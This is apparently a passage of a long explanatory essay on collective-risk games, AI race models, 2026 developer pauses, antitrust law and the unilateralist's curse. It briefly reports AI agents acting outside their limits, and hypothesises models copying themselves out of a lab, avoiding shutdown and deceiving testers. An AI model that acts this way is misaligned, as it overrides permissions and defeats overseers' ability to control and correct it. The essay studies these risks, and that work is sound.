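| Groups that reached the target | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal wealth** | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **Unequal wealth** | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Players mostly kept their pledges. In the last three rounds, equal groups pledged an average of €29.60 and paid €30. But the evidence is fairly weak, because there were only ten groups in each condition. Chance alone would produce a jump at least as large as the one from two groups to six about one time in twelve.

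Inequality made groups less likely to succeed because poor players no longer gained from splitting the remaining cost equally. If all six players paid €2 a round from the fourth round on, a rich player would end with €26, compared with an expected €20 if nobody paid. A poor player could expect €14 either way. In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich paid more and started early. They paid an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. When Tavoni and colleagues asked afterwards whether the rich should have paid more, 90% of the poor agreed, but only 62% of the rich did.

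Richer members of a group don't always take on more of the effort. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a version of the game with a 90% chance of loss and starting sums from €20 to €60. Players who started with less gave a larger share of their money.

### Larger groups and elected representatives

Most collective dangers involve more than six parties. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) put 351 students in Kunming, China, into groups of three, seven or eleven. The chance of loss was 50%, and the target rose with group size so that a fair share was always half of each player's money. Without communication, just over half of the groups of three succeeded, compared with over 30% of the groups of seven and about 10% of the groups of eleven.

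Each person had the same amount at stake, so the larger groups' problem was coordination. If each player had a 90% chance of paying their share and nobody covered for anyone else, all three members of a small group would pay 73% of the time, but all eleven members of a large group would pay only 31% of the time.

In other groups, players could tell the rest how they felt and what they expected by answering up to five yes-or-no questions between two rounds. Success rose to over 90% in groups of three, 60% in groups of seven and about 20% in groups of eleven. There were only eight groups of eleven in each condition, so the last increase probably reflects one extra successful group. Among the groups that failed, those without communication tended to give up once they fell behind, while those with it kept paying and ended only slightly short. Wang and colleagues found that free-riders' payments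 stayed flat throughout, and that more generous players raised theirs as failure approached.

Computer simulations also suggest that group size is a problem. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites work in which language models wrote strategies for a version of the game and simulated players copied whichever strategies earned most. Larger groups became selfish and ended up poorer.

In climate talks, and in any future talks on AI, negotiators act for other people. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of this in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*. They divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three, each with one representative who spent the country's combined €120. In comparison groups of 18 and of six, everyone decided for themselves. All the groups played three games in a row with a 90% chance of loss,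 and the countries could replace their representative after the first and second games.

In the first game, 60% of the groups of six reached the target, but only 33% of the groups with representatives did. The researchers had picked the first representatives at random, so voters could not have caused this gap. People seem to have been less generous when acting for others who were watching them. Elections then added to the problem, since the representatives who were re-elected after the first game had paid less than those who were voted out.

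Players mostly voted for candidates whose election pledges were like their own, whether selfish or fair. By the third game, fair players had made up the shortfall in 10 of the 15 groups with representatives, compared with 7 of the 15 groups in which all 18 players decided separately. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that the groups with representatives would have done better without them.

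### When nobody knows where the threshold is

All of these players knew exactly how much their group had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know the amount. They put 400 students in groups of ten, and each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip a player handed in earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group handed in too few, every member lost €15. Before buying any chips, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution.

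Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. Fifteen chips cost €6, which is well worth paying to avoid losing €15 if you expect the others to do their part. Other groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely, and that a spinning wheel would determine it after they had paid.

The uncertainty turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Once all ten players have bought their cheap chips, the group has 100, and each further chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. For a player who would lose €15 in a disaster, that reduction is worth €0.15. With the ordinary €0.05 benefit, the chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the ten players together. The group should therefore go on buying until it has 200 chips, but no individual has a reason to buy even one of the expensive ones.

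| | Threshold of 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Average group pledge | 147 chips | 158 chips |
| Average number handed in | 151 chips | 77 chips |
| Groups that avoided disaster | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was known, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, 82% gave less than their pledge. Groups in the uncertain version also needed more chips (200) to be sure of safety, but that doesn't explain why players pledged twice what they gave.

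Barrett and Dannenberg also made the size of the loss uncertain for some groups, who knew only that a disaster would cost each player between €10 and €20. All ten of these groups with a threshold of 150 avoided the disaster. People could evidently cooperate without knowing how bad the disaster would be, as long as they knew what would prevent it.

More precise science could restore cooperation. By the same arithmetic, buying an expensive chip is in a player's own interest when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips and the others have paid enough to bring the total within that range. In a 2014 follow-up, the same two researchers found that groups often avoided disaster when the range was small enough.

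A danger may also have no sharp threshold. *The level of climate-change mitigation depends on how humans assess the risk* (Hagel, Milinski and Marotzke, 2017) compared the usual game with one in which the chance of loss fell steadily, from 90% with an empty fund to zero at €120. Seven of 11 groups reached €120 in the usual game, but none of 11 did when the risk fell gradually. The groups facing gradual risk paid €87 on average, but their members took home more, €16.80 against €12.40, because partial payments still reduced their risk, while four groups in the usual game narrowly missed the target and lost everything. The gain in earnings was statistically clear only in an intermediate version, where the risk stayed at 90% until the fund reached €80 and then fell.

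At €87 the remaining chance of disaster was about 24%. Accepting that much risk may be a reasonable compromise when a few euros are at stake, but it would be a terrible one if the survival of a society were at stake.

### Whether repeated damage makes groups act

Many people hope that groups will learn from smaller disasters before a large one arrives. In AI policy, a warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that shows a greater danger is real. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti (2026) tested whether repeated damage strengthens cooperation in the collective-risk dilemma.

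The players were 540 students at the University of Nottingham, in 90 groups of six. The rules matched those of the 2008 game. Each player started with £40, and each group had a target of £120, with a 90% chance of losing everything if it fell short. Players could not communicate. They saw each person's payment after every round but had to add up the running total themselves, with pen and paper.

Thirty groups played this basic game. The other 60 also had interim targets of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the final sum, due by the second, fourth, sixth and eighth rounds. In 30 of these groups, every player lost £1 each time the group missed a target. In the other 30, the losses rose from £1 to £4, £8 and £16, so a group that missed all four targets lost £29 per player and could no longer afford the final target. Meeting the interim targets cost nothing extra, because the same payments counted towards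 the £120. A group whose members all steadily paid their fair share would have avoided all these losses.

Most groups suffered some interim damage anyway. Only nine of the 30 groups that faced small losses, and 12 of the 30 that faced growing ones, met every interim target. Payments rose as each deadline approached and dropped afterwards. Groups with interim damage reached the final target about as often as groups without it. In each of the three versions, most groups succeeded, but four groups that had suffered the heaviest losses went on to lose everything.

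Milinski and Innocenti attribute this to the makeup of each group. They call anyone who paid less than £20 over the whole game an "extortioner", because such players left the others to choose between covering the deficit and losing everything. Extortioners made up 35% of all players (190 people), and chance placed between none and five of them in each group. Their number and payments did not differ significantly among the three versions, so the damage seems not to have changed their behaviour.

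Over half of the fair players in the groups with interim damage paid more than £20, which rescued many groups. They could rarely rescue a group with four or five extortioners. One group with four extortioners did reach the target, because the other two players paid £40 and £28, which left the first with no money.

The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026), a press release about the study, describes extortioners as a fixed type whom nobody can discipline. The experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. Every loss fell equally on all six players, so nobody tried to discipline the extortioners in particular. A player who paid £18 because they had lost count would also be classed as an extortioner. First-round payments predicted a player's total, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61, but the total includes the first round, and correlations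 of that size are consistent with many players changing their behaviour. The press release also calls for binding rules, which the study did not test, although binding votes worked well in Hauser and colleagues' game about future generations.

The finding that damage made no difference is also limited, because with 30 groups in each version, a statistical test would usually miss even a rise in the success rate from 60% to 80%. An earlier study by Milinski and other colleagues found that an interim target encouraged rich players to pay on behalf of poor ones. In the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*, Milinski described that result as the first positive stimulus for negotiations that his team had found. Interim targets may therefore help some groups and not others.

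The bigger limitation for AI is that players in the Nottingham game learned nothing about the final danger from the damage they suffered, because they had known from the start that missing the target meant a 90% chance of ruin. A real accident might convince people who had doubted that AI was dangerous. The experiment is good evidence that losses alone don't stop free-riding among people who already accept the danger, but it can't show what happens when an accident changes people's beliefs. It also illustrates a drawback of learning from disasters, since groups that had paid for several had less money left to prevent the last one.

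### What the game would look like for AI

In laboratory experiments, participants contribute money. An AI developer might contribute by testing a system for another month before release, by spending more on security or by training its next system more slowly. A government might contribute by enforcing a rule that drives some investment abroad.

In the game, £4 from a generous player replaces £4 that a selfish player withheld. Safety work by AI developers is less interchangeable. If one developer releases a dangerous system, extra testing by its rivals does little to make that system safe. To the extent that the danger depends on the least careful developer, the others can't compensate for free-riders, and a single free-rider may be enough to cause the disaster.

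The developers would not bear the whole burden of restraint. If a slower pace delayed a medical discovery, patients would suffer without having had any say. Most countries have no frontier developer to slow down, so they can contribute little even though they would share in the harm. Arguments about who should give up what would therefore be harder to settle than those between the rich and poor players in Tavoni and colleagues' game, who at least agreed on how much money each had.

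In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a situation closer to the AI industry. Two companies each choose how fast to advance, while safety research advances steadily but more slowly. There is no risk as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits can strike at any moment. As in the 2008 game, the outcome depends on how likely the disaster is. When the danger is low, the companies race. When it is intermediate, racing and holding back are both equilibria. When it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing is not.

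Even a "low" risk can be dangerous, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that both companies' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if they keep pace with safety research, and that racing brings a constant yearly risk of disaster. The companies then do better by both holding back only if the yearly risk exceeds the extra 5% growth. At a yearly risk of 4% they would prefer to race, although a disaster would be more likely than not within 17 years. Racing is more profitable for both of them in that case, so they are not failing to cooperate. This is because the model assumes they count only their own lost profits and not the harm to others. Fudenberg and Koh point out that companies that did care about the wider harm would find restraint easier to sustain.

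In the model, both companies also know where the safety threshold lies, and in the basic version each can see the other's progress. If a company can hide its progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain because that company can build a lead before its rival responds.

Nobody knows where such a threshold lies for real AI systems, and experts disagree about whether there is one. Yampolskiy's fear of self-modifying systems implies a point beyond which people could not regain control, while the gradual progress that LeCun expects fits better with a risk that rises by degrees. Even people who believe in a threshold have not agreed how to measure the distance to it. Possible measures include computing power, the length of tasks a system can complete, and its ability to copy itself and avoid being shut down.

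If the danger begins at a threshold whose location is unknown, Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that developers would show much less restraint than they promised. If the risk is gradual, Hagel and colleagues' results suggest that developers would take some precautions and accept the remaining danger. The worst case would be a sharp threshold that people mistake for a gradual risk. Hagel and colleagues' players contributed an average of €87 when they knew the risk was gradual, which would have given no protection against a sharp threshold of €120.

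In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow the development of new capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run rival companies, soon voiced support. Experiments on pledges give reasons both to welcome and to distrust such statements. Players in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment knew how much the group needed to contribute, and they kept their promises. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment didn't know the amount and broke theirs. AI companies are closer to the position of the players who didn't know, so it makes sense to judge them by what they give up.

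### How far the games can be trusted

Losing €40 in an afternoon is much less serious than losing a company or a country. The players are also usually students who have never met. *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, examined 165 studies of climate cooperation, 67 of which used threshold games like Milinski's. Ninety-two studies used only students, and just 21 recruited from groups such as policymakers or people whose work the climate affects. Only 17 let players communicate, although real negotiators talk to each other.

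Martin and colleagues list seven ways in which the games differ from real climate problems, and several apply to AI. Players usually start with no history, but AI companies already have rivalries and products. In most games, people contribute money, whereas slowing AI down means giving up profitable activity. The reviewers found tentative evidence that groups miss the target more often when players can also take money out of the common fund. They also found two studies in which people's generosity in a game poorly predicted how much they donated to buy carbon credits. However, they think threshold games suit treaty negotiations fairly well, so the results may apply better to talks between governments than to the public's everyday choices.

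Outside the laboratory, communities have often looked after shared resources without ruining them or handing them to a single owner. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected examples in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined people who broke it and kept half of each fine. Farmers in eastern Spain ran shared irrigation canals for centuries with similar monitoring and small fines. Ostrom also described communities that failed, including Turkish fisheries where too many boats competed for the same fish. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found generally good support for the features she had identified in successful communities, such as clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated penalties.

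These communities relied on enforcement as well as goodwill. Devesh Rustagi and colleagues (2010) studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that managed forests together, and had their members play a cooperation game for money. Groups with more people who cooperated when others did had healthier forests, partly because those people spent more time on patrol looking for illegal woodcutters. The study only shows a correlation, but it is evidence that behaviour in games can reflect behaviour outside them. It also suggests that most of the games leave out an important means of enforcement, because players can't hold individuals to account. Milinski's players could see that somebody had paid nothing, but they couldn't find out who it was, complain to them or fine them.

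The leading AI companies have some of a village's advantages. There are few of them, many of their staff know each other, and they deal with one another year after year. But they can't see most of what their rivals are training, whereas Törbel's farmers could count their neighbours' cows. The farmers could also send fewer cows to graze one summer if they had sent too many the summer before. If there is a point past which people can't regain control of AI, companies couldn't find it by going slightly too far and then pulling back.

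## Competition between AI developers and actors who go ahead alone

An AI company that takes extra precautions may lose the race to a less careful rival. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much safety a developer would give up to win such a race. Researchers who later modelled AI competition have mostly built on this model or argued against it.

### The race model

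Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, *c*, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. A team that goes from complete safety to no precautions therefore gains one point. When µ is 2, skill can put a team up to two points ahead, so skill matters more than recklessness.

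The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium level of safety. If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, all *n* of them choose the same level:

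*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The teams settle there because a team that cut its safety slightly would lose as much as it gained. If it cut safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.005. Beating a rival is worth 0.4 to it, since that is the chance that its AI would work, so the cut would gain it 0.002. But it already had a one-in-five chance of winning, and in that case the cut would make a disaster 0.01 more likely, an expected loss of 0.002.

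All five teams would be better off if they chose complete safety together. Each would still win one time in five, and its expected payoff would be 0.2 instead of 0.08.

A team that knows only its own skill, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If everyone's skill is public, the best team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its safety by more than that lead. That isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety is no higher than the lead divided by *e*, so the leader chooses exactly that level and runs large risks when a rival is close behind.

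The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, but adding teams can lower it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

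The surprising result that ignorance is safest is in tension with the usual advice that AI companies should be open about their progress, and with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden progress makes restraint harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't reward a rival for slowing down, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep watching and responding to each other, which is closer to what real developers do. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later extended the race model and found that openness can raise or lower the risk, because it makes close rivals compete harder but discourages those too far behind to catch up.

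### When safety helps a developer to win

In the original model, precautions only slow a team down. A reader in a forum discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, objected that developers may need some kinds of safety for their AI to be any use in the real world. For example, a system that ignores instructions is both dangerous and a bad product.

Suppose that customers' trust and fewer breakdowns offset half of what a team's score loses through precautions, so that the score becomes *c* − *s*/2. Cutting safety then gains a team half as much, and the equilibrium level of safety doubles. In the five-team example, it rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If these benefits offset 60% of the loss, every team would choose complete safety.

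The Anh Han and colleagues (2020) modelled a race in which careless teams advance faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When setbacks are likely enough, careful teams prosper without regulation. At intermediate levels of risk, each team gains by being careless, even though all would do better if everyone were careful.

There is some evidence that safety practices attract staff. Dario Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which it adopts responsible practices and rivals copy them to compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this dynamic but suspects that some candidates name a practice only to fit in. His larger objection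 is that Anthropic also draws others into the race to build superintelligence. He thinks it could set the same example from second place.

Recruits and customers can reward only the precautions they can see. They will notice if a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but probably not whether a company spent an extra month checking whether an unreleased system was deceiving its testers. That kind of work matters more for preventing the disasters in the model.

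### What developers did in 2026

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. He also estimates that governing transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than controlling nuclear weapons was. The estimate comes from his own index, in a preliminary working paper. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes something closer to an assurance game, in which developers who would like to cooperate hold back because they don't know how the others will respond.

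Choosing between these readings is hard because, in both games, a developer that expects its rivals to race will race too. The games differ only in what a developer does when it is confident that the others will hold back.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. In June, it offered to slow down if every rival did the same. The Tech Trenches blog post "Same Song, New Ticker" dismisses this offer as a promise Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

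In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September the Associated Press reported a broader pause. Both pauses followed incidents in which the company's AI agents had acted outside their limits.

Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", called for outside evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies, common safety standards, and international coordination on the pace of progress. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would accept evaluators too. This was the easiest part to match, because accepting evaluators burdens a company much less than slowing down.

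The companies went on releasing products. Most of those that International Business Times lists for early October, such as a cheaper Claude and a new ChatGPT interface, reveal little about whether companies were slowing frontier development. Tech Trenches gives better examples from Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, though the site mostly recycles other outlets' reporting. Companies had probably begun work on many of these models before September, so the releases don't prove that anyone broke a promise.

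At the end of November, Amodei (2026) argued again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

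Anthropic also adopted a rule that its staff must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. They may use it for safety work during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The delay is meant to give people time to study each model before using it to build the next.

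Other companies made proposals the same day. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, under which developers would prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. The article adds that the earlier round of statements had produced a voluntary accord at the White House but no new laws.

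Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches objects that only the company knows when it had planned to start training and that it alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

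Even so, these small pauses are hard to explain with either of the two simple games. In both, a developer should rush if its rival does, yet Anthropic and OpenAI each slowed some work without waiting for anyone to match them. The most likely explanation is that some precautions benefit a developer enough to make up for the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect its model from theft, and OpenAI needed to regain control of its agents. Self-interest can justify a delay of a few weeks, but perhaps not one of a year.

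Amodei wants both verification and compulsion for any longer delay. Embedded evaluators might be enough in an assurance game, where each developer would hold back if it knew its rivals were doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each would gain by going ahead even then, governments would also need the power to block training. No developer has yet had proof that all its rivals were holding back, so nobody has seen whether it would then do the same. Developers' insistence that rivals go first on expensive delays looks like a prisoner's dilemma, while the quick agreement on evaluators looks more like an assurance game, so one game may not describe both.

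### Competition law

Developers might escape the problem by agreeing to slow down together, but in the United States that could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to produce less. A safety justification doesn't automatically make such an agreement legal. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous engineering.

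Within about a week of Amodei's September essay, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026) reports that the four plaintiffs each paid for one of the companies' chatbots and wanted to represent other customers too. They claim that the slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. That concession is sensible because American courts generally protect lobbying, even when competitors do it together. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public praise for a rival's essay may not amount to one.

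Officials have been sceptical about granting AI companies an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the division, argues that companies don't need an exemption for real safety work because the law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse.

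In 2014, both agencies said that companies exchanging technical details of cyberattacks were unlikely to break competition law. AI developers could probably share newly discovered weaknesses in their models on the same basis. Mondaq warns that agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases are different because they come closer to limiting output. New guidance would clarify what the agencies intend to prosecute, but private plaintiffs could still sue, and in American antitrust cases they can win three times their losses.

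Companies are therefore legally free to slow down alone, which puts them at the greatest disadvantage, but the law makes them nervous about the mutual promises that would reduce that disadvantage. A statute could solve this problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring with each other. This may be one reason developers have turned from voluntary coordination to asking for legislation.

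### Planning for a failure of prevention

Companies could also cooperate on what to do if something goes wrong. Mengesha argues that frontier safety policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing a model before release, and neglect joint responses. Each policy sets out what one company will do when its own model develops a dangerous capability. It doesn't cover what cloud providers, rivals and governments should do if, for instance, a model copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself, leaving nobody sure how serious the situation is.

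Mengesha argues that preparation is a public good, so each company has a reason to leave it to others to slow down or keep people on standby. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a precise commitment gives them less room to bargain with regulators. A badly chosen trigger can also backfire, because false alarms make people stop taking it seriously.

His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each company or agency would file a plan listing what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts among the plans. Participants might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised. He borrows the general idea from public health, where international rules require countries to report outbreaks promptly, and from nuclear safety, where countries use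 a shared scale to describe accidents.

Under the registry, which nobody has yet tried, companies would file their plans with a public authority rather than make promises to each other. This might lower the antitrust risk, an advantage Mengesha doesn't stress. His use of the climate experiments is less convincing. He cites them to show that players stop cooperating when they are unsure how others will respond. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, however, an uncertain threshold meant that no player gained by buying another expensive chip, whatever the others did. Reading the others' plans would not have changed that. If AI developers are in the same position, the bonds would matter more than the disclosure.

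### Whether race talk serves incumbents

Some critics suspect that leading developers warn about a dangerous race because the rules they propose would protect them from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that regulation would strangle new companies and hurt makers of open models, which anyone can download. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its advantage. He reasons that the fixed costs of compliance weigh most on small companies. For example, a compliance programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, and all the revenue of one that earns $20 million.

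How much this matters depends on who has to comply. Very few start-ups train frontier models, so a rule limited to those models would spare most start-ups. The longest wait that Amodei proposes would also apply to companies with new frontier models, including his own. Sacks's objection is stronger against rules for the many small, customised models that businesses use. Safety advocates worry about some of those models too, because people can remove their safeguards.

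The American Conservative also questions whether the proposed evaluators would be independent, reporting that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A company that chooses and pays its own evaluator has an obvious conflict of interest. This objection would be much weaker if a public body chose the evaluators and companies paid for them through a levy, and the case for having evaluators would remain.

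Talk of a race can also help established AI companies avoid rules. Amodei rejects a complete halt to AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, and other executives use rivalry with China to argue against regulation in general. Both positions would allow the leading American companies to keep building, which is a good reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain, although a warning can be true even if the company giving it benefits.

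### The unilateralist's curse

Having too many actors can cause harm even when they aren't rivals and all want what is best for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take some action alone and each judges independently whether it would do more good than harm.

Suppose the action would in fact do harm, and that each of ten actors has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. Each then has a 95% chance of holding back. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%, so somebody goes ahead about 40% of the time. For *n* actors who each have a chance *p* of getting it wrong, the formula is:

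chance that somebody goes ahead = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 20 actors the chance is 64%, and with 50 it is 92%. Even a group of careful people can do the harmful thing almost every time, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, in which the winner often pays too much because the highest bid comes from whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

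The 40% figure assumes that the ten make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same study, they would be wrong on the same occasions, and the chance would be only 5%. If no two were ever wrong on the same occasion, it would be 50%.

Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released rabbits into the wild, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who did so in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also describe the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first kept quiet. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, and this led to Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

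An actor who knows about the unilateralist's curse can allow for it. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that your decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead. In that case the others probably think it a bad idea, which is evidence against your own judgement. But if everyone always held back for this reason, their inaction would not be evidence of what they think, and you would be right to trust your own judgement again. The post's solution is for each actor who favours the action to go ahead only some of the time.

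The paper gives the example of 15 people who each judge correctly 75% of the time and who regard wrongly going ahead and wrongly holding back as equally bad. In that case, someone who favours going ahead should do so with a probability of about 15%. The table uses these numbers to compare three ways of deciding.

| How the 15 decide | A harmful act goes ahead | A beneficial act doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
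| Each follows their own judgement | 99% | Almost never |
| Each allows for the curse | 43% | 18% |
| They take a majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Private caution therefore helps a good deal, but a vote does far better because it uses what all 15 people know.

### Releasing model weights

The curse applies most directly to the release of a model's weights, the numbers that an AI system learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the system and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can't recall copies once people have downloaded them. If ten companies can each build a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and one of them releases its weights, the other nine achieve very little by keeping theirs private.

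Something like this happened in 2019, with much lower stakes. OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own copy but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, two graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a replica anyway. OpenAI published the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Leahy's restraint had made little difference, although in this case the release seems to have done little harm.

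Sharing weights with selected people can also create more actors. In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights online within about a week. If 1,000 people have a copy and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

The calculation applies only to releases that would do more harm than good, and many releases do more good than harm. Researchers use open weights to study how AI systems work, and small companies use them to avoid depending on a few large suppliers. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. People who accept that the curse exists can agree with that recommendation and still want a different way of deciding whether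 to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

Armstrong (2016), one of the three people who devised the race model, argued in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions in many fields already handle the problem. A chemist who wrongly thinks a molecule is safe does little harm by passing it on, because drug trials should catch the mistake. He thought the problem mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he said future AI was all three. He also thought small companies needed to worry less than large ones, since governments could more easily regulate their products afterwards. This doesn't hold for released model weights, because a later law can't retrieve them, even if the company is small.

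### Deferring to the group

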